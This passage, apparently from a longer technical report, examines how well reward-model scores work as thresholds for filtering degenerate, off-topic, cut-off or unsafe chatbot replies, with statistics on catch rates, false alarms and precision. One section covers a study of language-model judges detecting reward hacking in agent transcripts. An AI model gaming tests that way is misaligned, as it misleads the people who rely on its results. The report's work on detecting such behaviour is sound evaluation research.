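| URM-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 95% | 70% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 96% | 55% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 98% | 60% |

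Five of the six models should score an unrelated reply, such as an answer about eggs to a question about tax, well below most acceptable answers. This is the best available evidence that a threshold can catch one kind of degenerate response across prompts. But the estimates are sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The first Skywork model would catch 94% of unrelated replies at a 5% false-alarm rate, but about 80% at a 1% rate.

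Tulu's ranking accuracy is a misleading guide to how well it would filter off-topic replies. When it scored each response under five prompts, the response's own prompt produced the highest score 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and 94 to 99% for the other models. But the wrong prompt lowers the score only slightly relative to the ordinary spread of Tulu's scores, so a threshold would miss most off-topic replies.

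A developer could use that comparison as the filter by scoring each reply under its own prompt and four random ones, and rejecting it unless its own prompt gives the highest score. With the first Skywork model, this would wrongly reject about 1% of the HelpSteer2 responses. It would catch about 80% of unrelated replies, because one in five would score highest under its own prompt by chance. Adding more random prompts would catch more unrelated replies, but it would also reject more acceptable ones and require more computation, which is already five times that of a single score.

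Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the effect came from the match between prompt and response. When they replaced every response with the same polite sentence, the original prompt beat the random ones 19 to 21% of the time, about what guessing would give. The related prompts passed this check for four of the six models. For DPA and the older Skywork model, the original prompt still won 43% and 47% of the time with the fixed sentence, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of these two models' drop on related prompts therefore comes from the prompts alone.

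Good writing does little to raise the score of an off-topic reply. On the original HelpSteer data, a response rated one standard deviation higher for its own prompt scored between 0.20 standard deviations lower and 0.23 higher when paired with random prompts, depending on the reward model. These differences are small compared with the drops caused by switching to random prompts, except perhaps for Tulu, whose average drop on that data was 1.19.

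Scores fell less when the substitute prompt was closer to the original. In a smaller test with 170 to 199 prompts per condition, a substitute that asked only part of the original question lowered scores by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, and one that asked for more than the original lowered them by 0.67 to 1.19. A threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate would pass most of these replies. That is often right, because a reply that covers only part of the question, or more than the user asked, may still be useful.

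The training method also affects the drop. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 responses. Under random prompts, scores fell by about 2.8 standard deviations for the model trained on ratings and about 2.0 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which is trained on pairs. Under the table's assumptions, the first would catch 87% of unrelated replies and the second 64%. But ratings aren't necessary for a large drop, since the two Skywork models were also trained on pairs and had drops above 3.

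A filter also needs the whole conversation. A good answer to "and the second one?" looks unrelated without the earlier messages. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed everything before the user's last message, the score of the final reply changed, up or down, by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

### When the question is missing

Some reward models rely very little on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied four models that score solutions to mathematics problems and were trained on whether solutions were correct, not on human preferences. They sampled several solutions to each problem, altered the reward model's input, and had the model choose the best solution. The model should choose correct solutions less often if an alteration removes something it relies on.

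The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of problems for two of the reward models. The solutions in the first column came from a small general chatbot, and those in the second from a stronger mathematics model.

| What the reward model saw | Llama3.1-8B-ORM, best of 8 | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 1.5B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| No question | 32.2% | 66.1% |
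| A different question | 24.0% | 65.4% |
| Solution without its first half | 32.2% | 65.5% |
| Solution without its second half | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| No reward model | 24.8% | 64.4% |

The Skywork model improved results by 2.1 points over using no reward model, and the Llama model by 10.4. Removing the question reduced these gains by only 0.4 and 3.0 points, so much of the models' scoring seems to depend on whether the solution is coherent. Substituting a different question reduced the gains further and left the Llama model no better than using no reward model. The models evidently use the question when given one, but can give plausible scores without it.

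This is compatible with the Poolwise results, because a reward model can lower its score when an answer doesn't fit the question and still score an answer on its own merits when the model is given no question. The practical danger is a bug that passes only the response to such a model. The scores may still look normal, but the filter can no longer catch irrelevant replies.

The Skywork column is weak evidence, because the reward model's full gain there was only 2.1 points and the differences between rows are small. It is also unclear how far either result extends to chat. A mathematical solution usually restates the numbers in the problem, so a reader can often reconstruct the question from it, whereas a chat reply such as "Yes, on Tuesdays" contains much less information about the question.

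### Cut-off replies

The same experiment comes closest to measuring truncation. When Xu and colleagues removed the second half of each solution, the scores generally changed more than when they removed the question. Leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. But they measured the size of each change and not its direction, so the results don't show whether cut-off solutions score lower than complete ones.

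The accuracy figures don't resolve that question either, because every solution in a set was cut the same way. They show that half a solution contains useful evidence about whether the whole is correct.

Process reward models may also miss truncation, because developers train them to judge the steps so far. Three of the four reward models that Xu and colleagues tested are of this type. If the first five steps of a ten-step proof are sound, such a model should give them a high score. That score would be appropriate for those steps, but a filter based on it would pass an answer that stops before the conclusion. A preference-trained model is more likely to score the fragment low, since people rarely prefer half an answer to a whole one, but none of these studies measures how much lower the score would be.

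Chat models end each message with a special marker, but a reply that hits the length limit stops before producing one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scoring complete responses without the marker greatly weakened the wrong-prompt test. The drop in score under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four models and by 0.57 for Tulu. An engineer who scores a cut-off reply without adding the marker may therefore get an unreliable score. Adding the marker restores the normal format but removes a clear sign that the reply is unfinished. Recording separately whether the chatbot stopped by itself avoids this problem.

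### One-word replies

A filter that rejected short text would reject many good answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models treat the shortest replies. They used ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, parts of words, computer code, emoji and blank space.

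In all ten distributions, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the average score was −6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The highest-scoring answer, "freedom", got 3.4, more than six standard deviations above the average. Code fragments such as ".assertFalse" scored around −11. So when a prompt asks for one word, a good answer can score far above broken text.

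GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, not to code or stray symbols. "Pathologist" is an odd answer to the question, but it is a real and harmless word, and it scored −9.25 when the average token scored −5.3. A threshold low enough to pass it would also pass nearly all the meaningless tokens. A very low score from this model seems to indicate objectionable or unsuitable content rather than broken text.

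The two GRM models come from the same developer but give their lowest scores to different kinds of responses. A threshold that catches one kind of failure on one reward model won't necessarily catch it on another, even if an engineer rescales the scores.

Comparing a response's scores on opposite questions is a better way to recognise broken text. Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Real answers tended to score high on one question and low on the other, while many tokens scored low on both. A response that scores low on both is a plausible candidate for rejection. But non-committal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" scored high on both, so a reward model may accept an evasive reply to almost any question.

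One-token replies to a few prompts are an extreme case. A full sentence gives the reward model more context than a single word, so the odd ordering among the lowest scores may be less severe in normal chat. Still, that ordering contradicts the simple optimistic view that any readable answer outscores any unreadable one.

### Altered text with the same meaning

Acceptable replies vary in spelling, layout and wording, and a filter should tolerate most of this variation. The alterations in *reWordBench* include adding spaces around punctuation, putting the text in quotation marks, adding typos and paraphrasing. For code, one alteration shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces without changing what the program does. Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that return a score and three that choose between two responses.

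All ten models became less accurate at picking the better response, and on some alterations they fell below the 50% that guessing would give. The accuracy ranking of the seven scoring models also changed. The model that was most accurate on the original text no longer ranked first on 18 of the 28 alterations. Some alterations are deliberately confusing, such as adding "# bad" after every line of a correct program, but natural ones such as typing errors also reduced accuracy.

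Some alterations barely affected the ranking but moved the scores a great deal, which could push acceptable responses below a filter's threshold.

Rewording the prompt had much less effect in the Poolwise tests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under three paraphrases of its prompt, and the variation between paraphrases made up only 1 to 5% of the total variation in scores for the six main models. A filter should therefore behave similarly however a user phrases a request, so changes to the response are the larger concern.

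Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their loss for each response is:

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

If a response is rated 3 and scores 3, but its paraphrase scores 1, the first term is 0 because the score matches the rating, and the second is 40 because the two scores differ. Training therefore pushes the two scores together even though the original score is correct. On ordinary chat pairs, the alterations reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3% for a model trained without the second term, and from 90.5% to 82.6% for one trained with it. The improvement extended to alterations that weren't paraphrases.

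This method may help a filter more than a ranking, because it directly stabilises the score of a single response. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and if it tidied up clumsy responses, training would teach the reward model to ignore clumsiness. Wu and colleagues' tests don't cover degenerate text, so it is unclear whether the method also narrows the gap between broken and working replies.

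### Fluent but wrong answers

Detecting wrong answers requires different abilities from detecting degenerate ones. A reader can spot a loop or an off-topic reply without knowing the subject, but has to do a calculation to find an error in it. A reward model may therefore be excellent at detecting degenerate answers and poor at detecting wrong ones.

A benchmark can hide a reward model's reliance on formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Correct solutions scored lower and incorrect ones higher, so the reward models had been relying partly on the box.

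The gap between 95% and 73% accuracy widens when a threshold is used to filter solutions. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions are normally distributed with equal spread and all prompts share one scale, a threshold that rejects 5% of correct solutions would catch 75% of incorrect ones at 95% accuracy, but only 22% at 73% accuracy.

Reward models trained on correctness may do better at checking details. When Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in a question with random ones, scores changed more than when they removed the question or swapped it for another. The effect was largest on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This suggests the reward model compares the numbers in the solution with those in the question, which is only part of checking the answer.

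Reward-model scores can still be used to catch degenerate responses, but if that is the filter's only aim, rejecting a fluent wrong answer is a false alarm. A developer may welcome such false alarms, but they make the filter's results harder to interpret, because a low average score for rejected text could reflect many broken replies or many ordinary mistakes.

### Acceptable replies near the bottom

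Some acceptable content scores low because of its subject. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" −11.31, the second-lowest score of any token in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training data is the cause. If words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected responses, a reward model can learn to lower its score for the words themselves.

Researchers compared reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices on more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with visitors and 5,913th with the models, and "Electronics" ranked 78th and 3,966th. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and the website shows them pictures,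 so some disagreement is expected. But the gaps are too large to dismiss, and a low threshold could reject a disproportionate share of harmless replies about particular groups.

People and reward models also agreed least at the low end of the ranking, where a filter operates. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Christian and colleagues think the way developers collect preferences may contribute, because annotators choose the better response and never the worse one. That could make reward models more precise about good answers than about bad ones.

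Unusual wording can also lower a response's score. More common words scored higher in at least seven of the ten reward models on each of the three questions, partly because positive words are common. After Christian and colleagues accounted for this, the effect remained in two models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A correct reply that uses a rare technical term may therefore score slightly lower.

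Terse replies also risk low scores, since earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite found a strong correlation between reward scores and length. The high score for "freedom" shows that a reward model can give a short reply a high score when the prompt calls for one. But many prompts don't state a length, and the user may want only "Paris". These studies don't measure how often a threshold would reject such answers.

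A theoretical result helps to explain why weak but usable replies can end up near the broken ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied a common way of making training pairs, in which a developer samples several responses to a prompt and pairs the best with the worst. In a simplified version, the best and the worst come from separate batches of N responses. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model then learns the following score, plus an arbitrary offset for the prompt:

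score = log(chance of being the best of N / chance of being the worst of N)

The score depends on how a response ranks among the chatbot's other responses to the same prompt. Suppose N is 4, 2% of the responses to the egg prompt are the same loop, and all the others are better. The loop scores −13.1, a clumsy but usable answer that beats only 3% of the responses scores −10.4, and a middle-ranked answer scores 0. The clumsy answer's score is therefore much closer to the loop's than to a typical answer's.

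Suppose a prompt for a long table makes the chatbot loop 20% of the time. The loop is still the worst response, but it scores −5.9 because more of the other responses to that prompt are equally bad. Even if both prompts have an offset of zero, the loop scores 4.5 points higher than the usable egg answer, so no threshold can reject both loops and keep that answer.

Real reward models don't follow the formula exactly. They share weights across prompts, so they can learn that repetition is bad everywhere. Pukdee and colleagues also show that pairs drawn from a single batch only approach the simplified result as N grows. The example still shows a risk that arbitrary offsets don't cover. Loops may score too high on loop-prone prompts, where a filter has the most loops to catch.

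The evidence varies widely by kind of response:

| Kind of response | Evidence | Separation by score |
|---|---|---|
| Random gibberish | Averages about 21 points apart on one leading model | Strong, unless someone optimises the text against the score |
| Repetition loop | No direct measurement in these studies | Unknown |
| Empty reply | Pant's observations and the Poolwise correlations | Probably strong, but not measured |
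| Cut-off reply | Size of score changes in correctness-trained models | Unknown |
| Fluent reply to an unrelated prompt | Wrong-prompt test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski; RewardBench 2 | Strong for five of six models, weak for Tulu |
| Fluent reply to a related prompt | The same wrong-prompt test | Moderate for five of six models, weak for Tulu |
| Meaningless single token | Full vocabularies scored by Christian and colleagues | Strong against good one-word answers, poor against odd or sensitive ones |
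| Fluent but wrong answer (not degenerate) | Swapped answer formats in the tests by Wu and colleagues | Often weak once format gives no clue |
| Acceptable reply with altered spelling or layout | Score shifts found by Wu and colleagues | Uncertain, with no false-alarm rate |
| Acceptable reply with rare words or identity terms | One-token scores and EloEverything rankings | Can fall among or below meaningless text |

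## How much overlap a threshold can tolerate

Degenerate responses can score lower than acceptable ones on average and still outscore some of them. A threshold set where the scores overlap misses some degenerate responses and rejects some acceptable ones. How much overlap a filter can tolerate depends on how rare degenerate responses are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The limits for two normal distributions

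Let the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, with means that lie d standard deviations apart. To keep the formulas short, shift and rescale the scores so that degenerate ones have a mean of 0, acceptable ones have a mean of d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A filter that rejects everything below a threshold t then has:

catch rate = Φ(t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(t − d)

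As in the earlier example with means 3 standard deviations apart, the AUC depends only on that distance:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

If half of all responses are degenerate, the threshold with the fewest errors is halfway between the means, at d/2. It misclassifies a share Φ(−d/2) of each group.

Degenerate responses are usually much rarer than that, so a developer is more likely to fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 1%. Since 1% of a standard normal distribution lies below −2.326, the threshold must be d − 2.326, and the catch rate is Φ(d − 2.326). The last column below gives the resulting precision when 1% of responses are degenerate.

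| d | AUC | Lowest error at equal base rates | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 31% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 7% | 75% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2% | 95% | 49% |

Despite its AUC of 0.92, this filter misses almost two thirds of the failures, and nearly three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. Increasing d can't raise precision much above 50% at these rates, because 10,000 responses contain only 100 failures, and a 1% false-alarm rate adds 99 wrong rejections. To catch 90% of failures with 90% precision, the filter needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and a d of about 4.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.999.

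Five reward models did well in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's wrong-prompt test. Under the normal model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, they would catch 80 to 91% of replies to unrelated prompts but only 29 to 59% of replies to related ones.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and a low false-alarm rate depends on the lowest-scoring acceptable replies. Suppose d is 4 and 2% of acceptable replies, perhaps those with rare words or terms for minority groups, score as low as degenerate ones. The AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.988, but the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 95% to 50%. Developers therefore need to measure error rates at the threshold itself, because the AUC can stay high even when a small group of acceptable replies scores very low.

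### Choosing the threshold by cost

A 1% false-alarm rate is a convention. A better threshold minimises the expected cost of the filter's mistakes. If p is the base rate, the average cost per response is:

p × cost of a miss × [1 − Φ(t)] + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × Φ(t − d)

Raising the threshold slightly catches a few more failures and rejects a few more good replies. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance. If φ is the height of the standard normal curve, this happens when:

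p × cost of a miss × φ(t) = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × φ(t − d)

The ratio φ(t − d)/φ(t) equals e^(td − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

best threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(p × cost of a miss) / ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second lowers the threshold when failures are rare and raises it when misses are expensive. With a d of 3 and a base rate of 1%, the results are:

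| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 49% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 77% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 12% |

With a d of 1, if discarding a good response is as bad as letting a failure through, the best threshold is so low that the filter catches only about two in every 100,000 failures, so the developer may as well not filter at all.

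The same rule can be written as a probability. A filter should pass a response only if the chance that it is acceptable exceeds:

cost of a miss / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for a model that can either answer a question or abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(λ + 1). For a filter, λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times worse, the cut-off is about 91%, so the filter should reject a response that is 90% likely to be acceptable. Applying this rule requires a calibrated probability rather than a raw reward-model score.

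Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once, because the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rise with t. With a d of 3 and 100 failures among 10,000 responses, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 16 more failures but rejects 396 more good replies. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% keeps 89 more good replies but lets through 29 more failures. Only a larger d improves both rates, and a developer can increase d with a better reward model or with extra information, such as a repetition count.

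### The cut-off in Llama 2

Llama 2's developers passed the safety model's score through a sigmoid and flagged a response as unsafe if the result was below 0.15, which corresponds to a raw score of about −1.7. During training, they kept flagged responses but took their reward from the safety model instead of the helpfulness model. They did the same for every response to a prompt they had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe text.

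On Meta's safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a catch rate of 0.55. Meta doesn't give the false-alarm rate, and calculating it from these figures requires knowing how much of the test set was unsafe. If half of it was, then out of 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses, the threshold would flag 55 unsafe ones and about 7 safe ones, for a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

That assumption is probably roughly right. The mix of pairs in Meta's safety comparisons implies that about 44% of the responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the false-alarm rate was about 5%.

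Precision is much lower when unsafe responses are rare. If 1% of responses are unsafe, 10,000 responses include 100 unsafe ones. The threshold flags 55 of these and, at a 7% false-alarm rate, about 670 safe responses, so precision falls from 89% to about 8%. For at least half of the flags to be right, about 11% of responses would have to be unsafe.

Under the normal model, these rates imply a d of about 1.6. Lowering the threshold until only 1% of safe responses are flagged would cut the catch rate to 24% and raise precision to only 19%. The original threshold could still be worth using at a 1% base rate if one missed unsafe response does more harm than about 12 wrongly flagged safe ones. When a flag switches between two training rewards, a false flag probably does little harm. It would do much more harm in a product that withheld every flagged reply.

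### Where the overlap comes from

Overlap grows when the average gap between the groups shrinks or when the scores within each group spread out. Suppose the gap is 4 points and the variance within each group is 4, with real differences in quality contributing 1, the reward model's errors 1, and prompt offsets 2. The standard deviation is then 2, so the gap is 2 standard deviations (d = 2) and the catch rate at 1% false alarms is 37%. Removing the offsets would raise the catch rate to 69%, while removing the model's errors would raise it only to 49%.

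Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the score gap between two answers depends on how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. If 99% of them prefer a good answer to one that repeats itself, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 points. If careless annotators reduce that share to 95%, the gap falls to 2.9 points.

Disagreement about ordinary replies is much more common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors, which include false statements as well as degenerate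 outputs, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

Most disagreement is therefore about taste rather than whether a reply works, which is encouraging for a filter. But a reward model that learns the majority's taste may give a short, correct answer a low score even if many people would choose it. It may also give different scores to responses that people consider equal. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% when most called the pair a tie. A 76% chance corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2 points.

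The scores also don't indicate where people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores identifies pairs that divide annotators. For reward models that output a single number, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.58 to 0.65 for their own models, which predict a distribution for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with models that predict a mean and a standard deviation, trained on four datasets with annotator disagreement. A filter could use such a model to reject responses with a low mean and a small spread, and send those with a low mean and a large spread for another check, but an AUC of 0.65 is too low to rely on the spread alone.

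Model error also puts responses on the wrong side of a threshold. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a programming task that involves converting a fraction to a decimal. One correct program scored low, apparently because it packed several steps into single lines and was hard to read. An incorrect program scored high because it combined parts of two correct methods, a mistake that the researchers say even GPT-4 could hardly detect.

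*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for such errors inside an older reward model with 7 billion parameters by splitting its internal activity into features. Some features lowered the score for repeated text, as a filter against loops requires. Others lowered it for web addresses and for "I don't know", which are often appropriate. Stock phrases of thanks raised the score. The model was weak even at separating preferred from rejected responses, so newer models may not score text this way.

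Prompt offsets widen the spread in every group. Replacing the reward model with a chatbot that rates responses doesn't necessarily remove these offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that between-prompt variance made up 46% of the total variance in Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings on HelpSteer2 and 50% in Claude Haiku 5.5's. Both shares are within the range for their six reward models.

### Rejecting only the extremes

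A filter can use the score to decide only some cases. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that reward models are more reliable at high and low scores than at moderate ones. They had a code model write ten solutions to each of 164 programming problems, scored the solutions with a Bradley-Terry reward model and tested whether each one worked. They grouped solutions with similar scores and repeated the process ten times. The share of working solutions in a group stayed about the same across repetitions at high and low scores but varied more at moderate scores. The same pattern appeared on two other programming benchmarks and two sets of school mathematics problems.

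They also measured how well a straight line predicts a group's average correctness from its average score, using R², where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.886 for all responses and 0.952 when they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. It fell to 0.454 when they kept only the highest-scoring one.

Part of this pattern could appear even with a perfectly calibrated score. In a group of 50 solutions, chance alone moves the share that works by about 7 percentage points between repetitions if about half work, but by only 3 if 95% work. Removing the middle of a range also tends to raise R² by itself. Even a consistent group may not be safe to reject. If 30% of the lowest-scoring solutions work every time, a filter that rejects them all loses many good ones.

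The explanation from Zhang, Shen and colleagues is more relevant to degenerate responses. They argue that an answer with an obvious mistake is easy to judge, while one that tries a new approach is hard. Loops and gibberish are obvious mistakes, so a very low score may justify rejecting a response even if a moderately low one does not.

This suggests using two thresholds. The filter rejects responses below the lower one, passes those above the upper one and sends the rest to a second check, such as a repetition counter, a chatbot judge or a person. With a d of 3, a lower threshold that rejects 0.1% of acceptable replies catches 46% of failures. If 2% of failures score above the upper threshold, the second check receives the other 52%, along with 17% of acceptable replies.

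If the second check catches 90% of the failures it receives and wrongly rejects 1% of the good responses, the whole system catches 93% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, compared with 59% for a single threshold with the same false-alarm rate. This assumes the second check works equally well on all the responses it receives, but responses with middling scores may be hard for it too, especially if it is another model with similar training.

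The width of the middle range should depend on the penalty assigned to using the second check. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.2 for a check, and the check is always right. Passing a response with a 2% chance of being degenerate and rejecting one with an 80% chance then both have an expected penalty of 0.2, the same as checking. The filter should therefore send responses between 2% and 80% to the second check, pass those below and reject those above.

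### When a pooled AUC misleads

Developers often test a filter on responses from several sources, such as different chatbots or datasets. If the sources differ in both their failure rates and their typical scores, the AUC for the whole pool can be high even when the scores can't identify failures within any source.

In an extreme case, source A has 90 degenerate and 10 acceptable responses, and source B has 10 degenerate and 90 acceptable ones. Every response from A scores below every response from B, but scores are random within each source, so the AUC within each source is 0.5. The pooled AUC is still 0.90, because most pairings compare an acceptable response from B with a degenerate one from A. A threshold between the two sources' scores would reject everything from A, including its ten acceptable responses. A developer could accidentally create this problem by collecting loops from a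 small, old chatbot and good replies from a strong new one.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with six language models that judged whether a transcript contained reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the intended task. These judges are not reward models, but the statistics work the same way. The test used 5,021 transcripts from six sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.962 when all sources were pooled and an average AUC of 0.943 when each source was scored separately. On the two sources with long records of tool use, its AUC was 0.878. For the four strongest judges that covered every source, the catch rate at a common threshold was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those two sources than on the others.

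Pooling can also make a detector look worse. GPT-5 Nano had a pooled AUC of 0.817 but averaged 0.857 within sources. Its suspicion scores were also generally high, so the common threshold gave it a false-alarm rate of 35%.

Prompts can have the same effect as sources. In Landesberg's Chatbot Arena test, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all ordinary responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the pooled agreement came from recognising which prompts drew better responses overall. Recognising this can help a filter, but a filter that relied on it alone would reject good and bad replies to difficult prompts alike. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which limits the thresholds a developer can usefully set, and these might not include one that gives a false-alarm rate near the target.

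### What a filter's report should contain

A useful report gives the threshold, the data used to choose it, and the catch rate and false-alarm rate measured on different data. It breaks down the catch rate by kind of failure, because the overall figure depends on the mix. For example, a filter that catches 95% of off-topic replies and 20% of loops has an overall catch rate of 80% if four fifths of the failures are off-topic and the rest are loops, but 35% if only one fifth are off-topic. The report also breaks down the false-alarm rate by source, type of prompt, response length and topic, with the number of responses in each group. It includes results for a length check and a repetition counter on the same responses, to show what the reward model adds.

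Precision has to match the base rate in actual use. Measuring a catch rate of 75% to within five percentage points takes about 290 failures, and at a base rate of 1% a developer would need to label about 29,000 random responses to find them. Most test sets therefore contain extra failures, which inflates precision, as in Llama 2's case. The developer can correct for this with:

precision = p × catch rate / [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

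Here p is the base rate in use, which the developer can estimate from a smaller random sample. The correction works only if the extra failures resemble the real ones.

A detector's performance also depends on its exact input. Quan and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's full set-up, because small changes can have opposite effects on different models. Removing the written reasoning from transcripts raised the AUC of one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but in a separate test it lowered the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. For a reward model, the set-up includes its version, the chat template, the end marker and how much of the conversation it receives.

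Finally, the report should state how much harm it assumes a false alarm and a miss each cause. A filter is better than no filter only if its precision exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. At 43% precision, a miss has to be at least 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Users will weigh these harms differently, but as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out for abstention, only the ratio between them affects the decision. A developer can therefore publish results for a range of ratios and let users find the one that applies to them.

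## Whether a preference score can serve as a safety filter

A response stuck in a loop loses a comparison whether the annotator is judging helpfulness, accuracy or safety, but the result for an unsafe answer depends on the annotator's instructions. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. One response refuses and the other begins to set out a plan. An annotator judging helpfulness should prefer the plan, because it is more complete and better organised, while one judging harm should prefer the refusal.

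A reward model trained only on helpfulness isn't trained to give a harmful plan a low score, so a filter based on it could pass the plan and reject a refusal. Safety also depends more on the prompt than degeneration does. "I can't help with that" is the right reply to a request for a bomb recipe but not to a question about stealing a base in baseball, while a sentence repeated forty times is a bad reply to almost any prompt.

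### Helpfulness scores on dangerous requests

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI examined a reward model trained on comparisons in which annotators judged only helpfulness. Its training prompts included no unsafe requests. For each prompt that a chatbot should refuse, they generated four responses: an ideal refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't comply; two poor refusals, which might lecture the user or change the subject; and one response containing the disallowed content.

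They then subtracted the score of the ideal refusal from the scores of the other three. This set the ideal refusal at zero, so a reward model that scored good refusals highest would put poor refusals below zero and disallowed content lower still. The histograms showed no separation between ideal refusals, poor refusals and disallowed content.

Prompt offsets can't explain this failure, because the centring removed them. A filter with one threshold for all prompts would have to use the raw scores, so the offsets would affect it as well. The result is weaker evidence about degenerate responses, because the histogram groups poor refusals that abruptly changed the subject with coherent ones that only had a bad tone.

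Smaller reward models do worse. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them from small language models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Developers have used this dataset for more than 500 public reward models. On RewardBench pairs that set a refusal against a dangerous answer, the models trained only on helpfulness scored the refusal higher 0.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores are related to safety, but a filter that rejects low scores would be more likely to reject the refusal than the dangerous answer.

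### Adding explicit rules to the score

To fix this, Mu and colleagues added a second score based on written rules. They defined 21 propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's values" and "contains disallowed content". A language model grades each relevant proposition as yes or no, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature of the response.

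They also grouped the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable but logical, illogical, and disallowed. To get the probability of a class, they multiplied the probabilities of its propositions and rescaled the results across the five classes. These class probabilities are added as features, for a total of 18 to 23, depending on whether the prompt calls for an answer, a plain refusal, or a more sympathetic refusal.

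The illogical class covers nonsensical replies that don't follow from the conversation, such as a sudden proposal to talk about pizza, so grading for it in effect detects one kind of degenerate response. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader correctly judged whether a response was illogical 94% of the time, and the smallest 9%. The researchers had used the same responses to tune the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new text may be lower.

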